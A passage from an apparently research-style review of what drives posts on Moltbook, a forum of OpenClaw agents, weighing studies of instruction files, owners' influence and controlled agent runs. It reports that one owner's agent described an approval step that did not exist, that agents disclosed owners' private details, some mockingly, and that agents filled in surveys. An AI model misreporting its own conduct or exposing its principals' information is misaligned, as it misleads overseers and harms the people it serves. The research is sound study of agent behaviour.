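Li concludes that the suggestions account for a modest share of the forum's content. But this method counts specific phrases, so it misses paraphrases. An agent that wrote "Fixed Maria's tax spreadsheet this morning" would have followed the first suggestion without matching any listed phrase. The method can also produce false matches, since "stuck on" would match a post about a robot stuck on a staircase.

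The choice of phrases can change the result greatly. Li's search for the "my human" theme counted any post containing those words, and matched 17.2% of posts before the breach of 31 January. After the restart it matched 4.4%, about 13 times the 0.33% in the table. This broader search may count too many posts, though, because "your human" is also OpenClaw's usual term for the owner. An agent could pick up the phrase from its own AGENTS.md without reading Moltbook's suggestions. The true share of posts that followed a suggestion is probably above 2.46%, but neither search shows by how much.

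Posts that matched the suggestions averaged 38.16 upvotes and 23.45 comments, compared with 7.74 and 16.86 for the rest. Li thinks the suggestions may have steered agents towards subjects that other agents liked. However, Li classed 52.5% of the non-matching posts as promotional, compared with 16.6% of the matching ones, so a request for advice may have done well simply because it wasn't an advertisement for a token. A few posts with inflated votes could also skew the averages, and votes were easy to inflate on Moltbook.

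### What happened when the instructions changed

If Moltbook's instructions drove participation, rewriting them should have changed what agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the forum's three instruction files, saved between 30 January and 5 March, and found six changes. They then compared activity in the week before and the week after each change, or the four days after it for the last one. A limit on comments, introduced on 31 January, had no visible effect. The other changes and some of the results were:

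| Date | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | 90.1% of posts drew a comment | 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | 32.91 actions per new agent that day | 3.96 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | 24,055 cryptocurrency posts a day there | 4,167 |
| 25 February | Arithmetic test for posts, looser rules on following | 12,176 posts a day | 31,629 |
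| About 1 March | New heartbeat routine | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |

The March change is the most relevant to who starts a post. The new routine included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall in posts to that line. If they are right, it nearly halved the forum's output, and agents had written many of the earlier posts mainly because it was time for another visit.

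The evidence for this is only moderate, because the study has no comparison group of agents whose instructions stayed the same. Daily posts had more than doubled after 25 February, so some of the fall in March may have been the end of that surge. Even after the fall, agents were posting more than in the week before 25 February. The March routine also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%.

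The 8 February result is harder to attribute to the rules, which allowed new agents three posts and 20 comments on their first day. The average new agent's comments, calculated by subtracting posts from all actions, fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit. A better explanation is that the newcomers were different, and many of the accounts that joined that week probably did little except post automated commands to mint a token. *MoltNet* counts 356,389 of these posts on 9 February, 96% of that day's total.

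Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work, while soft guidance has little effect until it becomes a step in the routine. But the sentence they credit with the fall in March is soft guidance, since an agent could ignore it and still post. It is more plausible that instructions in the routine have more effect than advice elsewhere, though the failure of the new reply step is evidence against this too.

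Agents' choice of community is a better example of them following the files. In all 41 copies, every example of how to publish a post used "general", and 63.4% of posts went there. Token-minting commands made up 64.1% of the posts in that community. With those commands excluded, about 38% of the remaining posts were still in "general". An agent that copied the example would appear to have chosen its audience when it had only kept the sample value.

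The study also gives a more precise date, 5 February, for when Moltbook shortened the interval between visits. Li's data run to 10 February, so some of the regular accounts with more than six posts a day may have been following the forum's newer schedule.

Some features of the posts persisted through all six changes, including a flattering tone and very similar vocabulary across communities. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these features to the models, so a post's style can come from the model rather than from the owner or the instructions.

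### Public profiles as a test of character

*MoltNet* tested how closely agents' posts matched the descriptions in their public profiles, using the 32,915 agents whose descriptions had at least 50 characters. The researchers converted each description and post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the description and the post, which is higher when their meanings are closer. An agent that ignores its assigned character might seem to be choosing its own subjects.

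The researchers shuffled the posts and comments among the agents to see how often they would match by chance. They set the threshold for a real match at 0.6981, a score that only 5% of these random pairings exceeded. Among the actual pairings, 5.83% of posts and 11.03% of comments exceeded it. Posts therefore matched their agents' profiles barely more often than chance would predict, and comments about twice as often.

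The fit also weakened over time. For agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the full seven days. The median for random pairings was 0.4907, so by the end of the week a typical agent's own profile matched its activity about as well as another agent's did.

This is weak evidence of independence, because an agent's public profile doesn't show what is in its SOUL.md. The profile is a short description that the agent sends to Moltbook when it registers, while SOUL.md is a private file that can be much longer. An agent with "helpful AI assistant" in its profile could be faithfully following three pages of philosophy in SOUL.md.

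The profiles were also too alike for this test to work well. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62.0% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology. If two agents have nearly the same description, swapping their posts barely changes the score, even if both follow their descriptions closely. They also found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile, but this is partly because so many posts went to "general".

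Li looked for signs of SOUL.md by comparing each account's posts with one another. Accounts that posted at regular times had slightly less varied posts than those with irregular timing (diversity scores of 0.982 and 0.991), and Li suggests that character files kept the regular accounts more consistent. We can infer little about any one agent from a difference this small. Experiments that change only SOUL.md test its effect more directly.

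### Consciousness and "sovereignty" in the first week

Even when agents had much the same instructions, they differed in how often they wrote about the subjects that made Moltbook famous. An independent analysis of 86,823 posts, collected on 1 February, used a small OpenAI model to label posts by subject, and a post could have several labels. Removing spam and agents with fewer than five posts left 45,225 posts by about 3,600 agents. About 13% were about consciousness and 15% about "sovereignty", meaning agents' rights or freedom. Far more were attempts at social contact (52%) or dealt with tasks (46%).

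Discussion of sovereignty grew mainly because thousands of new agents were joining the forum. Among one early group of agents to join, 72% eventually posted about the subject, compared with 47% of the last group. An initial calculation had shown the opposite trend, which made sovereignty seem to be spreading from agent to agent. Among agents new to the forum, the rate of first posts on the subject rose from 24% in one 12-hour period early in the week to 81% in another three and a half days later. That calculation mixed up when agents raised the subject with whether they ever would.

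The grouped figures are also biased, because late arrivals had less time to reach the subject before data collection ended. The author therefore thinks the true figure is between the results of the two calculations.

The author also compared agents' exposure to posts about sovereignty. The forum had a median of 724 such posts in the six hours before an agent first took up the subject. For agents that were active at similar times but never took it up, the median was 728. The author concludes that an agent's disposition, or its owner's, mattered more than exposure.

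This comparison can't rule out the influence of other posts because it counts the posts on the forum, not the ones each agent read. Any two agents active at the same time would therefore get nearly the same count. An agent that read one striking post about freedom and an agent that read only about spreadsheets would both appear to have seen more than 700 sovereignty posts.

The labels are uncertain too, because the author spot-checked them but did not compare them with a set of human labels. The model's input also showed whether a post was an agent's first or its tenth, which could have affected the labels. However, the figure for consciousness is close to the 12.88% that Zhang and colleagues found using keywords.

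The difference in how often early and late arrivals discussed sovereignty is still useful, because the forum's instructions can't easily explain it. As far as the archived copies show, Moltbook changed only the comment limit in its instructions that week. Other possible reasons are different owners, different tasks and different posts in the feed.

### What early posts could not have learned in training

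Lewis argues that some of the early posts did more than repeat what the models had learned in training. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while people use it. OpenClaw dates from 24 November 2025, and most models' training data contained nothing about it. Moltbook was newer, and Lewis found no new version of a major model between the day Moltbook opened and the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. If an agent accurately described Moltbook before 5 February, the information must have come from text the model read during the run.

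One of her examples is the post about consciousness by Dominus, the seventh on the forum. Dominus mentioned its MEMORY.md file and wrote "My memory resets each session (continuity via files, not consciousness)". Lewis's argument is convincing for details like these but less relevant to the rest of the post, which discusses philosophical zombies (imaginary beings that behave like people but have no experience) and whether memory can produce consciousness. Models could have learned about both from much older writing.

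Ruling out training data doesn't show that the post was Dominus's own idea, because the details could have come from the agent's files, its owner or the forum's feed.

The line about memory most likely comes from the files. It is close to a paraphrase of the reminder in OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md that an agent starts each session fresh and depends on its files for continuity. Lewis notes that OpenClaw's files often invite an agent to reflect, but says Moltbook's instructions did not specifically encourage reflection. However, she quotes a version of the skill file that she first read in April. The version Li quoted in February suggested discussing "AI/agent life", which fairly describes Dominus's post.

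The feed is the clearest source for another of Lewis's examples. An agent called Carlotta wrote a post asking whether it wanted to be on Moltbook at all, and named Dominus, Jelly and DuckBot as agents whose posts it had been reading. Agents reacted similarly, on a larger scale, to the flood of token-minting posts. *MoltNet* found 886 posts about the flood in communities unrelated to tokens, and 305 of them were complaints. Moltbook's suggested topics probably didn't prompt these complaints, but the routine could still have brought the agents to the forum and invited them to post.

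The owner's influence is harder to detect in the text. The day after its famous post, Dominus commented that its owner often told it to "figure it out" and that the two of them updated its memory files together. If so, the owner could have raised the question of consciousness in those files or in chat without asking for a post. In another comment, Dominus said it had spent its "cron cycle" reading the forum. This suggests that at least some of its visits were scheduled, though the only evidence is the agent's own account.

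### How much a match is worth

A match between a post and an instruction is most useful for telling who started the post when the agent would have read that instruction only on a scheduled visit. SOUL.md loads in every session, so an agent with "Have opinions" in that file may write an opinionated post whether its heartbeat or its owner started the run. The match helps explain the post's tone, but not whether a standing instruction or an owner's prompt led to it. A match with the forum's suggested topics is better evidence of a standing instruction, because agents read Moltbook's files as part of their scheduled routine. It still isn't conclusive, since an agent might also read the skill file after its owner asks for a post.

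A match with a suggested phrase can be much stronger evidence of a post's origin than the lack of one. Suppose 5% of posts from routine visits contain the phrase, compared with 1% of all other posts. A match multiplies the odds that a post came from a routine visit by five. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability rises from 50% to about 83%. The lack of a match multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which lowers the probability only to 49%.

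A post that shares no phrases with the agent's instructions may still paraphrase them or follow an instruction that left the subject open. Under Moltbook's routine, agents returned to the forum and could post with or without using the routine's suggestions, so an original subject is not evidence that an agent posted on its own initiative.

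## What owners say, and how agents resemble them

An owner may know things that a post's text can't show, such as whether they mentioned Moltbook to the agent that morning. But no published survey of OpenClaw or Moltbook owners appears to report who prompted particular posts. The nearest evidence is a small set of interviews and a much larger study of how closely agents' posts resemble their owners' writing.

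### Surveys that come close

Several studies have surveyed people about OpenClaw without asking who prompted its actions. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) asked respondents to rate statements about trust and usefulness, such as "I feel sceptical about relying on OpenClaw". *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) questioned students before and after a 45-minute session in which OpenClaw carried out five tasks on a study computer. The students didn't own the agent and had no reason to post on a forum.

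*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) collects users' remarks about handing work to OpenClaw. One user explained that the rule "Verify before asserting" existed because the agent had once described an untested feature as working, which only someone who remembered the incident would know.

Lai and colleagues came closest to addressing who starts an agent's post. In July and August 2026 they interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents. One standard question began "Walk me through the last few times your agent posted" and also asked what the owner had been doing. The answers could reveal that an owner's message had led to a post, but the researchers didn't sort them by who had prompted each post. They also surveyed 53 owners. One item covered whether the agent started topics without instruction, but the paper gives no result for it.

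The published interviews mostly describe lasting arrangements. One owner, H, had an agent that posted and replied automatically every three hours. J used his agent to promote his professional platform, and "didn't really care too much about what it was saying" if it earned karma and avoided spam flags. E gave his agent no particular task because he wanted to see what it would do without him. E's agent had the most freedom of the three to choose its subjects, but he had talked with it at length about books and his own life, so some of its subjects could still have come from him.

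In the survey, 50 of the 53 owners had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. Thirty-eight had supplied their own material, given the agent a persona, or both. However, an owner can change an agent's settings without asking for a post.

The sample can't show how common dictated posts are. Lai and colleagues wanted agents that ran on a schedule, so they recruited only owners whose agents had posted at fairly regular intervals for several weeks. This excluded anyone who dictated two posts and then lost interest.

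### When agents answer for their owners

At the end of each interview, Lai and colleagues asked the owner to pass four questions to the agent, including one about what the owner decided and what the agent decided. Six owners returned answers. The agent of one owner, H, wrote "I cannot post replies on Moltbook or X without his approval", and added that this approval made its agency possible. H told the researchers that there was no approval step.

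E's agent wrote that it posted when it had something to say and "not on a schedule". Its account had passed the researchers' test for regular timing, but the test was loose. If the researchers used natural logarithms, an account needed only half of its gaps between posts to be between about a third and almost three times its typical gap. The agent's claim could therefore be true, but H's case is a good reason not to accept it without a log.

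This matters for surveys because people who own personal assistants can have an agent fill in the form. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three commercial agents on online surveys. In six of 35 attempts, a Claude agent wrote an optional comment at the end, sometimes stating that an AI had completed the survey. Most human participants skipped that question or answered briefly. Agents that don't identify themselves would be harder to spot.

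### Why an owner's answer may be wrong

An owner can honestly deny having asked for a post that their own message caused. For example, an owner may tell their agent at lunch that other agents would enjoy hearing about a bug they have just fixed. When the agent posts about it during an evening heartbeat, the owner may have forgotten the remark or never have thought of it as a request.

Long delays make this worse. Lai and colleagues asked owners about the 30 days before their agent's latest activity, and included agents that were last active up to twelve weeks before the mid-June crawl. An owner who answered in August could have been recalling a month that ended in March.

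Owners also have reasons to exaggerate an agent's initiative. A post that an AI decided to write attracts more attention than one its owner requested, which helps owners who have a product or token to sell. Alexander noticed an agent called Otto advertising an AI product connected with its owner, while a related Twitter account described the promotion as autonomous. He thought that, at best, an agent used on the project was advertising it. An embarrassed owner whose agent has insulted someone may also prefer to say that it acted alone. Some owners will claim credit for a clever post, but motives for denying involvement seem more common.

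The owners who answer are also unusual. Lai and colleagues contacted 285 owners for the survey and kept 53 responses (18.6%). All 11 interviewees were men, and eight worked in technology. The researchers had told several interviewees that their agents stood out for distinctive posts, and acknowledge that this may have primed them to think about novelty. An owner who has just heard that their agent is unusually original may be less likely to mention having suggested the subject.

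### A survey that starts from a post

A better survey would draw posts at random, including posts by accounts that posted only once, and ask each owner about one of them. Researchers would have to write within a day, before the transcripts of isolated scheduled jobs leave OpenClaw's live store. The invitation would link to the post without praising it or calling it surprising. The main questions could be:

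- In the two days before this post, did you send your agent any message about Moltbook or about this subject?
- Did you write or edit any of the text?
- Which files or scheduled jobs tell your agent to visit Moltbook or to post there?
- Did you change any of those instructions in the past week?

Each question would need a "don't know" option. The researchers would then ask owners for the log of the run and of the previous two days, with private passages blacked out, and pay them extra for it. Comparing the logs with the answers would show how often owners misremember. The researchers could use that error rate to correct the answers of owners who sent no log, but only if those owners were equally accurate. That may not hold, because an owner who wants to hide a request they made to the agent is less likely to send a log.

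The response rate would matter more than the number of replies. Suppose 18.6% of owners answer, as in the survey by Lai and colleagues, and 60% of them truthfully report making no request. The share of all invited owners who made no request could then be anywhere from 11%, if every owner who didn't answer had requested the post, to 93%, if none had. Inviting ten times as many owners would not narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same.

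### 10,659 agents and their owners

Luo and colleagues compared what agents and owners had written, rather than relying on owners' memories. In early February 2026 they collected the posts of every Moltbook agent that had posted, along with up to ten recent tweets by each agent's owner. They removed the standard tweets that owners post to claim their agents. This left 10,659 agent-owner pairs, with 44,588 posts and 69,559 tweets. The median agent had posted only twice.

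They measured 43 features of each owner's and each agent's writing, grouped into topics, values, affect and style. For topics, they counted keywords per 1,000 words. Values covered moral vocabulary and political leaning, affect covered sentiment and emotion, and style included word length, pronouns, emoji and capital letters. For each feature, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if owners and their agents fall in exactly the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

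| Group | Features | Significant links | Median correlation | Strongest significant link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 6 | 5 | 0.101 | Cryptocurrency (0.166) |
| Values | 7 | 6 | 0.043 | Political leaning (0.061) |
| Affect | 12 | 10 | 0.064 | Negative wording (0.153) |
| Style | 18 | 16 | 0.077 | Capital letters (0.174) |

Thirty-seven of the 43 links were statistically significant. To check that the links didn't just reflect interests common to everyone on the forum, Luo and colleagues randomly reassigned agents to owners 10,000 times. The same 37 features were more alike in the real pairs than in the random ones.

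The links are real but weak. The strongest, for capital letters, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ranks. Luo and colleagues also used a language model to score how similar each owner and agent's overall writing was. Real pairs averaged 0.288 and random pairs 0.205, a difference of about half a standard deviation. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a real pair would score higher than a random pair about 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. That difference is enough to establish a pattern across thousands of agents, but it shows very little about any one post.

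The true resemblance is probably stronger than these figures indicate, because ten tweets and two posts are a noisy sample of anyone's writing. Among the 2,258 owners with a full ten tweets, the correlation for cryptocurrency rose from 0.166 to 0.219.

Agents could have influenced some of the owners' tweets. Luo and colleagues argue that they can't have, because the tweets came first, but they collected each owner's latest tweets on 7 February, five days after the last Moltbook posts in the sample, and didn't exclude recent ones. An owner who spent that week quoting their agent on X would appear to resemble it. Some agents may also write posts on X themselves. In the interviews by Lai and colleagues, one agent described itself as active there and another called its owner's posts "genuinely collaborative", though the second was H's agent, which had invented the approval step.

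### Three explanations for the resemblance

An agent might resemble its owner because the owner configured it that way, for instance by describing their own interests and tone in SOUL.md. It might also have picked up the owner's habits from conversations, documents and tasks, which Luo and colleagues consider the most likely explanation. Or the owner might have dictated the posts.

To test the first explanation, the researchers looked at the roughly 5,300 agents with no public bio. Thirty-three of the 37 links remained significant, and the median correlation across all features was 0.074, slightly above the 0.067 for the full sample. So the bio isn't the source of the resemblance, but an agent without one can still have a long and detailed SOUL.md.

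They next checked whether pairs that were alike in one respect were also alike in others. If owners configured only particular traits, such as topic or tone, we would expect little correlation between the different kinds of resemblance. The average correlation was positive but weak, at 0.092. The strongest was between affect and style (0.224), and all those involving topics were below 0.05. Luo and colleagues concede that an owner could specify everything in one comprehensive file. Dictation would also produce this pattern, since a person who writes a whole post supplies its subject, mood and punctuation together.

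Another test compared agents only with others that mentioned the same combination of topics. Nearly all the other links remained, so the resemblance isn't just due to, say, cryptocurrency fans all writing alike. All three explanations are still possible.

| Finding | Configuration | Accumulated context | Dictated posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents resemble their own owners more than random ones | Fits | Fits | Fits |
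| The resemblance persists without a public bio | Fits, because SOUL.md is private | Fits | Fits |
| Different kinds of resemblance go together | Fits if one file covers everything | Fits | Fits |
| The resemblance persists without irregular accounts | Fits | Fits | Fits if many owners dictated only one or two posts |

Following agents for longer could help show whether the resemblance comes from stored context or from SOUL.md. Participants in *VisionClaw* (2026), a study of an assistant on smart glasses, began with simple questions about things like weather and news. Weeks later, their requests drew on stored memories, calendars and notes. If this kind of context produces the resemblance, it should grow over months, whereas a new SOUL.md should change an agent's writing almost at once. The Moltbook sample covers only the forum's first week, which is too short to show growth over months.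 Some agents may also know a lot about their owners from the start, since one participant in the glasses study had imported years of Google, Facebook and ChatGPT records.

There is some evidence that agents don't grow steadily more like their owners. Lai and colleagues found that agents' posts became less varied over their first four weeks and slightly more like other agents' posts. If agents were absorbing more and more from their particular owners, we would expect their posts to become less alike. But the change in similarity between agents was small, and the researchers didn't compare the posts with the owners' own writing.

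A post's resemblance to the agent's owner would show who started it only if the owner had dictated it. An agent shaped by its SOUL.md or by months of conversation could post in its owner's style during a heartbeat, after a request, or unasked.

### Tests for accounts run by people

Luo and colleagues start by treating every post as "proactive, self-initiated expression" and state, citing the platform's documentation, that people "cannot directly author posts". But people could post directly using the exposed keys, and nearly all of the study's posts date from before Moltbook replaced those keys. Even a post that a model wrote wasn't necessarily self-initiated, because Moltbook gave agents a routine that told them to visit the forum and invited them to post.

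Other studies differ on whether people write some of the posts. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) describes its archive of posts as containing "no human-generated content". *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some of the content may come from people imitating agents, and *When Agents Talk* reports that people got past the forum's agent verification to run spam campaigns.

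Later in their paper, Luo and colleagues test this possibility by removing accounts that looked human-run and checking whether the resemblance remained. Removing the 942 agents that showed several warning signs in their timing left 36 of the 37 links significant. Removing the 2,142 agents with a coefficient of variation above 1.0 left 32 significant and changed the average correlation by only 0.009. The five links that lost significance had been among the weakest.

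These results offer limited reassurance because both tests needed at least three posts per agent. The 6,462 agents with fewer posts passed automatically. They make up about three-quarters of the sample that remained after the second test, so most of that sample was never checked. An agent whose owner dictated one post on the first evening and never returned would always have stayed in.

A simple calculation shows why this gap matters. Suppose some owners dictated everything and the other agents didn't resemble their owners at all. If both groups had similarly distributed scores, the overall correlation would be roughly:

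Overall correlation = share of dictated accounts × correlation among those accounts

The median correlation for style was 0.077. If dictated posts matched their owners' tweets closely, with a correlation of 0.77, dictation on a tenth of accounts could produce that median. But Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark of only 0.10 to 0.15 for one person's style on two platforms. At that level, between half and three-quarters of all accounts would have to post dictated text, which seems too many. It isn't clear that the benchmark applies here, because the work they cite for it is about how speakers in imagined dialogues adapt to each other.

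The researchers also split the sample in half by each of 18 possible signs of automation, such as overnight posting, number of posts and variety of vocabulary. In each of the resulting 36 groups, between 26 and 36 of the 43 features showed a significant link. The half with more regular timing had the fewest, 26, while the half with less regular timing had 32. Owners dictating more of the irregular accounts' posts could explain this difference. But an account needs many posts to score as highly irregular, so the irregular half probably also had more text, which makes weak links easier to detect.

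Agents that posted more between midnight and eight in the morning had 36 significant links, compared with 32 for the rest. If owners were dictating posts, agents that posted more while their owners slept should have had fewer links. But the study used US Eastern Time for everyone, so those hours may not have been night for some owners.

Together, the splits make it unlikely that a small group of irregular accounts produced all of the resemblance, but they don't rule out that many owners each dictated a post or two.

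### Personal information in agents' posts

Luo and colleagues also looked for posts that revealed something about an owner's health, finances, location, work, habits or relationships. They had a language model, Claude Haiku, read every post, kept only its high-confidence findings, and ignored anything already in the agent's public bio. They counted 6,220 such posts (14.0% of posts) by 3,685 agents (34.6% of agents in the sample).

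Two of the researchers checked samples of the results by hand. They rejected 12.0% of the high-confidence findings and 41.1% of the medium-confidence ones, and found disclosures in 1.7% of the posts where the model had found none. Applying these rates to the whole sample gives about 8,000 disclosing posts, or 18%, so the published 14.0% is probably too low. The check couldn't establish whether the disclosed information was true, and Luo and colleagues accept that a model may have made some of it up.

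About three-quarters of the disclosing posts mentioned the owner's work. One agent, for example, wrote that it helped its human with Android development. Such posts match one of Moltbook's suggested topics, so many of these disclosures may come from agents following the forum's instructions.

A second model labelled 47.4% of the disclosing posts negative or mocking, which the researchers take as a sign that many owners hadn't planned the posts. That inference is reasonable for the mocking posts, about a tenth of the total, though an owner might have asked for a joke at their own expense. Negative posts are weaker evidence, because a sympathetic account of an owner's illness or debts would also sound negative.

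Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to disclose something, with the chance rising by 1.32 percentage points for each standard deviation of resemblance. After the researchers removed accounts with a CoV above 1.0, the link stayed significant only when they also adjusted for differences such as the number and length of posts.

Even a disclosure that the owner never wanted doesn't show that the agent started the post. If an owner tells an agent to introduce itself on Moltbook and the agent mentions the owner's diagnosis, the agent chose to include that detail, but the owner prompted the post.

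## Controlled runs and replays

Most attempts to explain a Moltbook post start after the agent has published it, when outsiders don't know what the agent had read. An experimenter who sets up an agent knows this from the start, because they write its files, choose its model, set its schedule and decide whether to message it. They can then change one of these inputs and see how the posts change.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

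For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Sarah Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on the live forum for a week in spring 2026. One was a control with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Four others each had a different SOUL.md, four ran on different models, and four had different rules in AGENTS.md about acting freely and keeping memories. All thirteen used the same HEARTBEAT.md, and each ran for about 400 scheduled sessions.

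| Agent | Difference from the control | Mean words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Communities used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 91.9 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | SOUL.md: cryptic, says little | 9.3 | 0.0 | 5 |
| Mirror | SOUL.md: adapts to others' tone | 84.3 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Contrarian | SOUL.md: challenges consensus | 122.1 | 23.4 | 7 |
| Explainer | SOUL.md: explains everything fully | 261.5 | 6.2 | 9 |
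| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.6 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.5 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.9 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.9 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Drifter | Rules: acts freely, no memory | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, keeps memory | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Maverick | Rules: acts freely, keeps memory | 89.0 | 18.6 | 8 |
| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93.2 | 5.3 | 11 |

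SOUL.md had the largest effect on length, with a 28-fold difference between Oracle and Explainer. Both agents followed their files closely. Oracle's included "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and "Never ask questions", and Oracle asked none. So an agent can keep to its SOUL.md through hundreds of visits to a busy forum. It's less clear that SOUL.md has more influence than AGENTS.md, because the instructions in the two files weren't equally drastic. The two cautious agents were told in AGENTS.md to prefer "short, measured responses", which is much vaguer than Oracle's instruction, and Ghost still wrote slightly more than the control.

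The comparison between the control and the four agents on other models is flawed because their instructions differed as well as their models. The control's scheduled instruction was to engage according to its SOUL.md personality, while the other four agents' was just to engage with the platform. Comparing those four with one another avoids this problem, and Opus still wrote more than twice as much per item as GPT.

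Each condition also had only one agent. Ghost's rules told it to think carefully before joining new communities, yet it used more of them than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it never settled into favourites because it had no memory, but Drifter had no memory either and used only five. With a single agent of each kind, nobody can tell whether Ghost's rules or chance produced the difference. Running 400 sessions doesn't settle the question, because OpenClaw carried each agent's conversation over from one session to the next, so an early habit could persist all week. The agents could also influence one another, and the Sonnet and GPT agents had at least one long exchange on the forum.

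Every session also began with an order to engage. The agent then had to find three interesting posts and comment, and only new posts were optional, under the heading "Post (if inspired)". How often each agent took that option would be the most useful figure here, especially for Maverick, whose rules encouraged posting, and Sentinel, whose rules discouraged it. Wilson and colleagues collected the number of posts, but their published results combine posts with comments. Even separate figures would only show how agents respond to a standing instruction, because no agent ran without the order. The experiment therefore shows what shapes routine posts, but not whether an agent would post unasked.

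### Alexander's own agent

In a much simpler test for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked his own copy of Claude to take part in Moltbook, and it wrote comments that he found much like everyone else's. In one, it connected another agent's post about the gap between sessions to its job for him, debugging files for a mod.

Alexander knew what he had asked for, so this is good evidence that an agent can write in Moltbook's typical style without anyone dictating the text. The experiment is very limited, though, because he used one agent, gave no counts and judged the resemblance himself. He also prompted the agent, so the trial doesn't show what it would have done unprompted. When he asked whether its comments came from a genuine place, the agent answered that it was "some mixture". Alexander pointed out that readers then face the same problem in interpreting that answer.

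### Agents with no task

To find out what agents do unasked, researchers have to run them without assigning a task. This is difficult because a model needs some prompt to run. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) notes that even agents that choose their own goals work within a system prompt. The wording of that prompt can push them towards activity.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each for ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the software started the agent again with its own notes. The agents could store memories and message a human operator, who normally only replied. Their prompt told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. In all 18 runs they found something to do:

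- Seven runs produced projects. One agent spent its ten cycles designing and debugging an algorithm based on ant colonies.
- Four ran experiments on the agent itself, such as predicting its own next action (the prediction failed).
- Seven turned to philosophy, mostly about the agent's own nature.

The model strongly influenced the result. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. One Opus agent planned in its first cycle to explore the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle S1nth posted about on Moltbook about five months later. A model can evidently take up such subjects without reading a forum or being prompted by an owner. This weakens the argument that a person must have introduced Moltbook's philosophical themes, though it doesn't show where any particular post came from.

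However, besides removing the task, Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. The operator's replies also had some influence. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerged when it was free to investigate.

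With a less insistent prompt, agents produced nothing in most runs. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of realistic public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing plans. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was "Do what you want.", "You have no assigned task." or an invitation to explore and decide what to do. The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time. When the prompt asked for a short summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

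| Model | Open-ended runs that produced a file or self-chosen task |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% |
| Apertus 8B | 90.0% |

These figures suggest that a direct order matters a great deal and that the rate of unrequested activity varies between agents. A high rate doesn't imply much initiative, since most of the files Apertus wrote were boilerplate. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so the set-up may explain some of the inactivity. Most of the models were also small or already old by late 2026, and newer ones may act more often.

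Kozachek and Srivastava let only the agents change the folders, because new events would make it impossible to tell whether an agent was acting on its own or reacting to its surroundings. They acknowledge that agents that mainly respond to events will look less active in this test. Moltbook has many events, so the low rates may not apply there.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents built on OpenClaw on the internet for about twelve weeks, with no assigned tasks. They classed a message on the chat service Discord as a reaction if someone had written in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. The spontaneous share was low at first. In late April the researchers removed default instructions telling the agents that they had no independent goals and should stay silent when idle. They also told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the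 real world". The spontaneous share then rose steeply. The researchers think the new wording probably caused much of the rise, but they made other changes during the run and can't separate the effects.

The 15-minute rule shows only that nobody had written to the agent recently. A message sent during a heartbeat counts as spontaneous even if the agent was following instructions in a file, and an answer to a request from an hour earlier counts too. Session logs are better evidence of what prompted the agent. One agent built a small game that looks like its own project, but largely because a stranger had asked for one in a forum comment.

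A closed copy of Moltbook would combine the advantages of these experiments, because agents could read and reply to each other and the researchers would know every prompt. Earlier simulations of online communities worked roughly like this. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) points out that the designers of those simulations chose the model, the prompts and who could talk to whom, whereas Moltbook has none of these controls. No published study appears to have built such a copy and removed the instruction to post from half of its agents.

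### How to replay a post

A controlled replay applies the counterfactual test to a single post, by running the same agent again from a saved state with one input changed. For a post on Moltbook, the steps would be:

1. Restore the agent as it was just before the run, including its character and memory files, its checklist and its conversation with the owner. Set the clock to the original time as well. Otherwise the agent will find that its last visit was months ago and always decide that another is due.
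2. Build a stand-in for Moltbook that returns the feed, notifications and instruction files from that day. It should accept a new post and record it without publishing it.
3. Connect the same version of the same model, with the same settings.
4. Run the agent many times with nothing changed, restoring everything before each run.
5. Remove the owner's message and repeat. Then put it back and remove the instruction to post, and finally remove both.
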